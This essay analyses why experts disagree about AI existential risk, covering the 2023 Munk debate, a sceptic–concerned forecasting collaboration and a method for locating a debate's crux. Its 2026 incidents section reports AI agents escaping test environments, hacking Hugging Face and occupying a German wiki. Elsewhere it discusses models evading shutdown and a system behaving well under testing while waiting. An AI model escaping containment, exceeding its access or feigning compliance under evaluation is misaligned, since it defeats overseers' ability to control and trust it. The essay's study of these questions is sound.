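Public debates reward speakers for winning over the audience. On 22 June 2023, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains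 votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

The swing in the debate vote may be an accident. The blogger Karl von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for final votes by email. If 500 people replied, chance alone could shift the result by about four points in either direction, and those who replied may not have been representative of the audience.

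By von Wendt's account, the winning pair disagreed with each other. LeCun thought that superhuman AI was possible and that engineers would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it wouldn't arrive in the foreseeable future. An audience can count both views as reasons to vote no without noticing that, if Mitchell is right, the engineering LeCun described is unnecessary. In the collaboration, each of them would have had to write down a probability for the same event, which would have made the disagreement obvious from the start.

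People also misunderstand numbers in live debates. Von Wendt, who follows the subject closely, came away believing that Bengio had put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range came from a show of hands at a workshop and was about whether superhuman AI would arrive.

Yet the collaboration changed barely more minds in eight weeks than the debate did in an evening. Its advantage is that readers of its results learn which events each side cares about. A debate is a reasonable way to introduce the public to a subject, but a committee that has to write a rule needs a collaboration.

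### The incidents of 2026

The sceptics in the collaboration mostly found theory unpersuasive, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would raise their estimates of the risk. In 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments, hacked Hugging Face and occupied a German wiki for two months, which looks like the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for.

The sceptics' and concerned participants' own forecasts show how much movement to expect. If evaluators found that models could copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. That tenfold increase would still leave the groups 24 percentage points apart. The incidents alone are weaker evidence than such a finding, because an agent that goes unnoticed may not be able to survive a determined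 attempt to switch it off. A sceptic who moved from 0.1% to 0.5% this year would have acted consistently with the forecast, but the change would be too small to notice in a television debate.

LeCun wasn't in the study and never made such a promise. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, similarly held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Jerry Kaplan, another veteran of the field, was also still unconvinced by the case for doom when Lehmann interviewed him in October (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026).

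Geoffrey Hinton drew the opposite lesson, warning that an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

Hinton's point is close to LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked. Both men describe systems that pursue an assigned goal without regard for anyone else. LeCun concludes that engineers should build better containment, while Hinton worries about what such a system will do once it can get past it.

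An event changes a person's estimate only if it was more likely under one view than under the other. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1% estimate that AI is hard to control. This sceptic thinks an escape was 90% likely if control is hard, and 80% likely even if it is easy, because companies are careless. The escape raises the odds by a factor of 90/80, and the estimate becomes 0.11%. Another sceptic starts with the same estimate but had trusted companies to take precautions, and gave an escape only a 10% chance if control is easy. This sceptic's odds rise by a factor of nine, and the estimate becomes 0.9%. LeCun, who says that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, can reason like the first sceptic, but he would be more convincing if he had published that low opinion of their security before July.

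Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who were in the second sceptic's position, admitted that they had trusted companies too much but kept their general theory. This change is more about how well society responds to danger, one of the main things that divided the two groups in 2023, than about whether AI systems will acquire goals that threaten people.

Bengio's views had shifted much more three years earlier. He had read a few safety papers over about a decade, but knowing the arguments hadn't been enough to change his mind either. According to von Wendt, he thought superhuman AI was a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

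### How to find the crux

Before looking for the crux of a disagreement, both sides should check that they are discussing the same claim. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk in Lex Fridman's podcast, separates premises about definitions from factual, causal and moral ones. In the Munk motion, "poses an existential threat" could mean a one in a million chance or a 50% chance. "There is at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" is specific enough to accept or reject. If they still disagree, a moderator can work through five possibilities.

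1. **Fact.** Ask each person to describe what has already happened in words the other accepts. If they can't, the next step is to get the incident report or the test results, and the argument can wait.
2. **Forecast.** Choose an event that will or won't happen within two or three years. Ask how likely it is, and what each person would think of the main risk in either case. If the two answers are the same, the event isn't a crux for that person, however often they bring it up.
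3. **Value.** Give both people the same imaginary probability and ask what they would do. One sceptic in the collaboration thought policy should be no different for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than for a 25% chance. That person could draft a law with someone from the concerned group tomorrow. If two people would act differently on the same number, better forecasts won't help them.
4. **Burden of proof.** Ask what should happen if no better evidence arrives before the decision. One person may want to continue until somebody shows that the technology is dangerous, and the other to stop until somebody shows that it is safe. They then need to argue about the cost of each mistake.
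5. **Trust.** Ask whose change of mind would change theirs. If both name only their own allies, they can choose a mixed panel now and agree to take its verdict on the next piece of evidence seriously.

The moderator would probably settle the facts quickly with LeCun and Hinton, then find that their forecasts differ on whether a properly built test environment would hold a much more capable system. Independent security specialists could build one and give a company's strongest model a month to try to escape. LeCun should say beforehand what he would conclude if it escaped, and Hinton what he would conclude if it didn't. Hinton might answer that a really clever system would behave well during the test and wait. In that case, a model that stayed inside would do little to reassure him, and the moderator would have to ask what other evidence could.
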